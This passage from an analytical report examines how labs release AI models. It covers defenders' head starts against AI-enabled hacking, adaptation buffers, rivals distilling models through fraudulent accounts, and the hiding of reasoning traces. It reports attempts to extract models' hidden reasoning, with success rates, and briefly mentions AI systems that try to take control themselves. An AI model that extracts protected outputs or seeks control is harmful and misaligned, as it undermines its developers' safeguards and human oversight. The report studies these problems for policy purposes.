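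Limited access also left out most defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, bringing the total to roughly 200, but the company thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 could still protect many others, because many people rely on the same software. A patch for Firefox protects everyone who installs it, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital's own specialised software gets no such protection unless someone examines it too.

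### The policy response

Politicians also responded to a model that the public couldn't use. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called Mythos Preview proof "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so stricter rules could easily have missed them. Now that the dangers had appeared, he wanted binding rules like those for aircraft.

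His proposal would require qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. He found many policymakers more open to action, but thought their early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

By then President Trump had signed an executive order that Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a larger government role. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order as a call for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order came less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whereas President Biden's order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release.

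This timing suggests that a public release is no longer necessary to get governments to act, but it doesn't prove that Mythos Preview caused the order. Amodei also has a stake in this account, since he runs the company that made the model and was promoting its legislative proposal. By the time officials heard about Mythos Preview, chatbots had been public for more than three years. Britain also had an institute that could test the model. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute had run the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models. The government had set up the institute's predecessor only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. An announcement backed by an independent test may be enough for governments that are already paying attention, but it would probably have achieved much less in 2022,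 before ChatGPT.

Lifland doubts that limited access can replace a public release. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, he argues that full public use does more to show what a model can do and to spread awareness of it through society. He tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

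The Firefox fixes are evidence against his view in software security, because a small group's work protected many other people. His argument is stronger for preparation that depends on wide public understanding, since people outside the programme could not learn from reading about patches how Mythos Preview would affect their job or school. His test of global catastrophe also leaves out smaller attacks, such as a wave of break-ins at hospitals, which could still be a good reason to wait.

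Lifland writes that refusing dangerous requests is easier in biology than in hacking, where refusals also hurt defenders. Someone testing their own network asks for much the same help as someone attacking it. Anthropic later used filters of this kind on Fable 5, so the model could be released to the whole public without giving most defenders the help they needed.

### A game about head starts

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice that Anthropic faced as a mathematical game. An AI company has a new model that helps both attackers and defenders. It first chooses W, the number of weeks for which only defenders will have the model. Setting W to zero means a public release. The company can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48-week game.

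A defender and an attacker then race over a few flaws in the same software, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch on about 11% of machines a week, which matches an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

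An attack in a given week does damage equal to

d × (1 − c),

where c is the share of machines with the patch and d is the damage when no machine has it. Landolt and colleagues set d at 1, so a total loss of 10 is equivalent to ten weeks of attacks on completely unpatched machines. The company's payoff is the defender's result, which also subtracts a small cost for each action the defender takes, minus a cost for every week the company keeps the model from the attacker.

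Each step has some probability of succeeding in a given week, and a stronger AI model raises that probability. A step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, so adding up 1/κ for every step gives the average length of the whole process. The table shows this sum for a single flaw, using the paper's estimated probabilities and one week for shipping. It leaves out the attacker's option of working from the patch.

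| Models in use | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 34.7 weeks | 39.3 weeks | 4.6 weeks ahead |
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | 1.5 weeks behind |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | 3.1 weeks behind |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | 1.5 weeks ahead |

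Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half weeks. Users also install patches no faster than before, so an attacker who is ready earlier has more time to strike unpatched machines. When only the defender gets the new model, the patch ships before the attacker is ready.

The solution of the full game supports the same conclusion. When both sides upgrade from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's result barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's result improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26.

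The attacker's advantage with Mythos Preview comes partly from the model improving attacks more than patching. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of building an exploit in a given week rises more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chance of testing a patch successfully only triples, from 0.12 to 0.37. Landolt and colleagues attribute the advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the defender has the same extra steps with GPT-4o and still ships first on average. A future model that improved patching more than attacking could make equal access better for defenders.

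If there are two flaws and each week of delay lowers the company's payoff by 0.05, the company does best with a head start of 24 weeks. This improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with public release and lowers the company's payoff by 1.2. To test how much the answer depends on the estimated probabilities, Landolt and colleagues randomly varied them 150 times for each pair of successive models, assuming a single flaw.

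| New model, replacing | Share of trials in which a head start was best | Median best head start | Reduction in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, replacing GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5, replacing o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6, replacing Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview, replacing Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The result is less certain than these percentages suggest. A panel of five simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities from benchmark results and companies' reports. The random trials used the differences between the five answers as the measure of uncertainty. If GPT-5.1 overrates AI models' ability to build exploits, for example, all five experts may share that error, and the trials won't reveal it.

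The benefit also depends on the attacker staying one generation behind until the head start ends. That would not hold if someone stole the model or another company released an equally good one. The game includes no rival AI company, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between companies to future work. Suppose a rival releases an equivalent model to everyone in week 8 of a 24-week head start. The last 16 weeks then protect nobody, but the delay still reduces the first company's payoff by 0.8. A company that expects this has reason to choose a shorter head start, or none.

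The 24-week head start is therefore a poor guide to policy. It depends on a penalty for delay that the researchers chose and on a defender with only two flaws to fix. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best head start for Mythos Preview, and the real defenders had thousands to fix. In the game, the whole defending side also gets the new model at once, but Anthropic did not give it to all defenders at once.

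The more general finding, that defenders gain from being ahead of attackers, doesn't depend on these figures, and it affects the comparison between releasing a model and holding it back. In the earlier formula, r0 is the speed of preparation without a public release and r1 is the speed with one. If selected defenders can patch software just as fast without a public release, r0 equals r1 for this kind of preparation, and patching doesn't justify losing any time to competitors. If public release mainly helps attackers, r1 could even be lower than r0. For schools and employers, which need to see what people do with a model, r0 may be much lower than r1.

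### Adaptation buffers

A head start lasts only until attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the idea of an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During that time, people know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner presented the idea as an alternative to keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious users indefinitely.

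She expects indefinite control to fail because reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, even though training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year. What once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to keep such a capability from spreading would have to watch more and more people, and would still become less effective. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

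Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to cheaper computing and better algorithms. These let more people reach a given capability, but also let developers with the largest budgets build stronger models. Defenders could use those stronger models against attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but that it is only part of what society should do during the buffer.

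Much of the remaining preparation doesn't require access to the model. Toner's examples include teaching the operators of power grids and other infrastructure what attacks to expect, planning for recovery after a major attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these examples as a sketch. The people doing this work need a credible forecast of what malicious users will be able to do, and published test results can provide one.

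Society can lengthen the buffer by making it start earlier or end later. Better forecasts and tests make it start earlier. Holding back openly available versions of a dangerous model makes it end later, and Toner favours doing this for a limited time. Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it, so part of the buffer had passed before most people knew it had begun, though some partners had access for the last few of those weeks.

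Several things can shorten the time available to prepare. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes widely used models much better at hacking. Rivals may also catch up quickly. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Overall progress may also speed up. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

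A buffer of 6 to 12 months is long enough to fix hundreds of bugs in Firefox, which Mozilla did in one month, but too short for many other kinds of preparation. For example, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Toner herself warns that the buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks if AI advances very fast.

She also limits the idea to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves. Giving defenders early access can therefore be the best policy against hacking even if Lifland is right that a wide gap between companies' internal and public models makes an AI takeover more likely.

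The drawback of starting the buffer early is that the announcement alerts rivals as well as defenders. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test scores and examples of what it could do, and one of its launch partners, Google, develops frontier models itself. The access terms let partners use the model only for cybersecurity. If partners kept to those terms, rivals learned what was possible but got few of the model's outputs to train on.

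## Training rival models on a released model's outputs

Once a model is public, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its answers. They learn that a capability exists and also get worked examples of it.

### How distillation works

A developer chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs in real software. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards refusals, duplicates and answers that fail a check. For code, the check can be as simple as running the program. The developer then trains its own model, called the student, to reproduce the remaining answers. This step is known as supervised fine-tuning.

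Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y1 to yN, the student's training minimises

L = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yN | x, y1, …, yN−1)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. L falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

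In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. Each term log p(yt | …) becomes a sum over every possible token v,

Σ q(v) log p(v),

where q(v) is the teacher's probability for that token. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% and "but" 10%. A student with access to q learns all three figures from one example. A student with only the text sees a single word, and would need many answers to the same prompt to work out the proportions. Text alone therefore carries the same lesson but takes more data to teach it.

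Rivals usually have only the text a released model produces. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't expose the information needed for the original distillation method.

Filtering can partly make up for this. If a teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts and the rival keeps only the correct ones, the student trains only on correct solutions. A rival can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write practice tasks for it. These uses help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever led to success.

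In 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned a small Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, resembled a much more expensive chatbot. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style far better than its factual accuracy. Those early imitations learned mostly from short answers, but developers now collect long records of models reasoning and using software tools, which contain much more of the method behind an answer.

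### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, while DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers.

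Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It attributed the campaigns to the companies using network addresses and details of the requests. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, a rival can start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as it is released, although the rival still has to process the data and train on it.

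Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further distillation to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those counts.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
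| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some exchanges had uses other than producing examples for a student model to copy. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

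The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported that Alibaba, which Anthropic first accused in June, had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was one of the seven companies that Anthropic named in September.

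The Chinese government gave a fuller answer in September, when its Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Many Western commentators were unsympathetic to Anthropic too. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that the company had paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The ministry and these commentators questioned whether Anthropic has any right to complain, but they didn't dispute the counts in detail.

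Other American accounts support the general accusation. Three US security agencies issued an advisory on 8 September naming six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). But the exchange counts come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

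### How much data the campaigns yielded

Lambert independently estimated how much data Moonshot and MiniMax collected in the February campaigns. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. His team had used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune an open model called Olmo 3, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. By this estimate, the two companies had enough data to meaningfully improve their models' later training.

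He may have been too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. On his assumptions, they come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model takes around 4 billion. But DeepSeek's requests were varied, and some only asked Claude for grades, so the comparison overstates how useful the exchanges were for distillation. In any case, DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times its February total.

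The February data were small compared with all the text a frontier model learns from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, so 150 to 400 billion would be 1% to 3% of that. By the same estimate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would hold 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 25%. This probably overstates the amount of useful text, because a request in a long coding session often repeats the whole conversation so far.

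These percentages are also a poor measure of how much the outputs help a rival. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge from enormous amounts of ordinary text, while fine-tuning teaches it to apply that knowledge and needs far less data. A few billion tokens from Claude can't replace pretraining, but they may save a rival much of the work that comes afterwards.

### Estimates of the benefit

The clearest measurements come from cases where the student model's developer had full access to the teacher model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Epoch AI compared their scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Model size here means the number of parameters a model uses for every token.

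| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model kept nearly all of the teacher's score on MATH but lost more than 22 points on GPQA. Epoch AI estimated that distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Judging distillation by MATH alone would therefore greatly overstate its benefits.

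Broader comparisons suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. Epoch AI concluded, in what it called a weak guess, that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap in computing severalfold but doesn't close it. A gap that large existed in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

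A simple calculation turns such a saving into time. Suppose distillation lets a follower reach a given capability with s times less computing, and that cheaper chips, better algorithms and a growing budget would otherwise improve the follower's reach by a factor of g each year. Distillation then saves

12 × log s / log g months.

With s = 3, it saves a year if g is 3 and just under six months if g is 10. These growth rates are invented, and the formula assumes that computing is the follower's only constraint. Still, it shows that the same technical saving gains the follower less time when the whole field is moving quickly.

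Experts disagree about how important distillation is. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April that it can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to Chinese companies' published innovations. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, based on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how researchers do it. Those papers are good evidence of effort and intent, but they can't show how well the companies would have done without distillation.

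ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance is not among the companies Anthropic has accused of distillation. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro model performed poorly for the amount of computing used to train it, as one would expect if avoiding distillation put a company at a disadvantage. But Epoch AI says the same of two of xAI's Grok models, and ByteDance differs from its competitors in many other ways.

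### Can distillation take a follower past the leader?

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but not level with them or ahead. He said it weakens US export controls by letting Chinese companies build much better models than their chip supply would ordinarily allow. He opposed banning open-weight models and asked for action against large-scale distillation instead.

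Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, fits Amodei's description. It scored 57 on a broad index of capabilities, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks earlier, but behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). However, a chip shortage could hold Moonshot back just as well as any limit to distillation could. Amodei believes in both, and K3's position behind the leaders doesn't separate their effects or show how far behind Moonshot would have been without Claude's answers.

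Followers have sometimes done better on particular skills than he suggests. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

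Lambert also sees no fixed limit on how good a model trained this way can become. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once better than the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to training on Opus's outputs. A student model can surpass its teacher when its developer filters the examples well, combines several teachers or adds training of its own. Amodei's claim is more convincing as a forecast about companies short of chips than as a general rule about distillation.

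The best technical reason to expect a limit is that a student model trained on a teacher's successful work may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Its examples mainly cover situations that the teacher's actions led to, so a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made may put the student in a situation that none of them covered. This hardly matters on a short question, but it does on a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and the student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each, it finishes 37% of the time if it can't recover from any of them. If it can recover from nine in ten, it finishes 90% of the time.

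Reinforcement learning addresses this problem because the model practises on its own attempts, including its mistakes. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning, and that distilled examples mainly help a model get started. DeepSeek had trained one version of R1 to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. The post concludes that Chinese progress would not slow much without access to American models. The researcher says Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so he knows the method well but has some interest in defending it. Lambert agrees that reinforcement learning needs the student model's own attempts, and adds that generating them takes most of the computing.

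But records of a teacher model's work on long tasks can include its mistakes and how it corrected them, especially if they contain its reasoning. A public model can also supply much of what a rival needs for reinforcement learning, the stage that imitation can't replace. Anthropic reported that Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild the software environments in which developers had worked, and several companies used it to grade answers.

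K3's results don't show the expected weakness either. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects that end in spreadsheets, presentations and memos, it came second only to Fable 5. It did better against its rivals there than on the broad index. Moonshot also trained K3 in other ways, so this doesn't prove that distillation taught it to recover from errors, but it suggests that any such gap in what a student model learns can be filled within the same product cycle.

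### Hidden reasoning and limits on access

Companies have responded mainly by hiding the most useful part of the output, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Developers now often show users only a summary of these steps. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that in Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on full reasoning from Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that students learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

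Summaries therefore reduce the value of what a rival collects but leave much of it. The 8.6-point difference measures only what full reasoning adds to a summary, not everything the student gained from Claude.

Companies also try to stop users from extracting their models' hidden reasoning. In an internal OpenAI test, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic combines limits on the reuse of hidden reasoning with automatic detection and account bans.

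These are large reductions, but a rival may not need much data. If a cut of 90% to 99% applied evenly to Alibaba's campaign, 1.5 to 15 million exchanges would still get through in three months. Fifteen million is close to the February total for all three accused companies. At 10,000 tokens each, even 1.5 million exchanges would contain 15 billion tokens, well above the 4 billion in Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1. Anthropic can measure how much less data leaves its servers, but any effect on rivals' models won't be visible until their next releases.

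The defences also cause problems for other users. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but the company charges for some blocked requests. It has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning distillers away. A company under more financial pressure might keep such customers.

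O'Shei objects that users who can't see a model's written reasoning may notice too late that an automated task is going wrong. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign of a problem. Hiding it to slow rivals can therefore also make it harder for the public to find a model's faults and prepare for them.

Distillers can also switch to another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. If one company withholds its model, rivals therefore lose only its advantage over the next-best model they can use. MiniMax's quick move to a new Claude model suggests that this advantage has some value, but it is much smaller than the total benefit of distillation.

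### Legal measures

Terms of service have long prohibited using outputs to build competing models. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers worried about this ban in 2022 and 2023, but companies took no action against them. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, lists copyright, breach of contract and other legal wrongs as possible grounds for a lawsuit. Copyright is a doubtful basis because it protects human works, and a model wrote the answers. A contract claim fits better, but an American company would still have to enforce it against a competitor in China.

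In June 2026, US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over the alleged theft of intellectual property, as DW reported. China has promised countermeasures if the United States acts.

There is little sign that these warnings deterred anyone in the first months. The White House published its memorandum in April, and the largest campaign Anthropic has measured ran from May to July. Actual sanctions might do more, since a company could lose its foreign customers. Lambert doubts that governments can fully prevent distillation when access is spread over so many accounts, and thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

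### What a limited release prevents

A company can prevent most distillation by not selling the model to the public. Anthropic saw distillation attempts only against its generally available models, and none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It may have missed some attempts, but a few hundred vetted organisations are much easier to monitor than millions of customers. Lambert mentions a middle course, offering the best model only inside the company's own products, not through an API. He expects no leading company to give up API sales soon, because they are too important to the business.

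Even so, limiting Mythos's release did not keep its most dangerous skill, hacking, rare for long. By the end of September, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Zhipu had apparently achieved this without any of Mythos's outputs, by combining its own work with what it could learn from weaker models that were still on sale.

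## Catching up once a release shows what is possible

Zhipu's progress suggests that rivals don't always need a model's outputs to catch up with it. They can also learn from a release that an approach works, find out how the leader did it, and use the new model to help with their own research. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent any of this.

### Knowing that an approach works

A company with limited chips has to choose which research ideas to try. Suppose an attempt costs $1 million and success would be worth $5 million. If the idea has a 10% chance of working, the average return is $500,000, so it isn't worth trying. At 90%, the average return is $4.5 million. A competitor that demonstrates the capability raises this chance for everyone else, even if it explains nothing about its method.

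How much time a rival saves by learning a method depends on how long it would take to find that method itself. Suppose ten methods look plausible, only one works, and each takes two months to test. A company that knows only that one of them works needs 11 months on average if it tests them one at a time. A company with enough chips to test five at once needs three months on average. A company that already knows the right method needs two. Publishing the method would therefore save the first company an average of nine months and the second only one.

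News of Mythos Preview reached China even though the public couldn't use the model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" and China's own work to sharpening swords. This is one analyst's reaction and doesn't prove that any company changed its plans.

Public rankings also show each developer where it is behind. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. They found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag their competitors, and that a growing number of models cluster near the top.

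This pattern fits the idea that companies work on weaknesses that rivals' releases expose. But Raman and colleagues also give a simpler explanation. If each further improvement costs more than the last, a developer that is behind gains more from the same investment, whether or not it has studied its rivals. Developers also kept their own strengths in particular categories, so they were not just converging on the same model.

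### The replication of GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best-studied case of rivals catching up without copying a model's outputs. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing the model's size (175 billion parameters), design and mix of training text, but did not release the weights. Competitors therefore knew which method had worked and roughly how to carry it out, but had to do the training themselves.

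DeepMind caught up within seven months of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It had trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by December 2020, but didn't announce it until a year later. Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, came out in May 2022, two years after the paper.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how models like GPT-3 spread. He concluded that the main obstacle for other developers was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with the right skills. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do was one of the main things that sped them up, and free software for training large models and donated computing also helped.

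Meta needed skilled engineers to train OPT-175B even with a published method to follow. It used 992 Nvidia chips, and hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in two months. OpenAI's paper described what to build, but not how to keep that many chips working together for that long. Meta then published its training logbook, which gave the next team some of that knowledge.

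We can't use this history to separate the effect of the release from the effect of the paper, because OpenAI opened its API to selected developers within weeks of publishing, and both generated publicity for the model. Some developers would probably have trained such models anyway, because OpenAI researchers had published evidence in January 2020 that language models improve predictably as they grow. The gap between DeepMind's seven months and Meta's two years also shows that the same information was much more useful to some companies than to others.

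### What has changed since GPT-3

Leading American companies now publish much less about their methods, so rivals have to learn more from the products themselves. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used to train it.

A model's price and speed give some clues about how it works. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a fast, cheap model probably uses relatively few. The estimate is loose because outsiders don't know the company's profit margin or how efficiently it runs its chips. If a model takes longer over harder questions and answers them better, it is probably using extra computation to reason before it replies, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. Rivals can learn from these clues what kind of method to look for, but not the details of the training.

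Open-weight releases reveal much more, since anyone can inspect the model's design. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights less than two weeks later, although Anthropic had written in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. Any developer behind Moonshot, including American ones, can now study K3's design.

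Competing models also appear much more often than they did in GPT-3's time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the models sold on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026 and closely examines the leading models of four developers. Over its life, each of these models faced between 48 and 74 releases from other developers that were better or only slightly worse, more than one every two weeks. Most of these releases were not replications, because many developers were already working on similar models. When a new capability appears now, many companies therefore already have trained staff and working systems, and they need less help to reproduce it than Meta did in 2020.

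The shortage of chips that Cottier identified still matters, especially in China. Anthropic cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also argues that better algorithms can't make up for the shortage, because finding them takes many experiments that also need chips. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export controls, but it also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers describe the shortage as a chief constraint. Knowing what is possible saves a rival from using chips on approaches that don't work, but the rival still needs chips for the final training run.

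### Using the released model for research

A rival can also use a public model to write training code, analyse experiments and suggest new ones. Such help accounted for most of the speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, but Anthropic could use its internal models. A rival with only the public versions would probably gain less, and the difference would grow the further public models lagged behind internal ones.

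The benefit of a release is smaller still if rivals already have a good assistant. Suppose AI speeds up a share w of a company's research work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole of the research then runs

1 / (1 − w + w/s)

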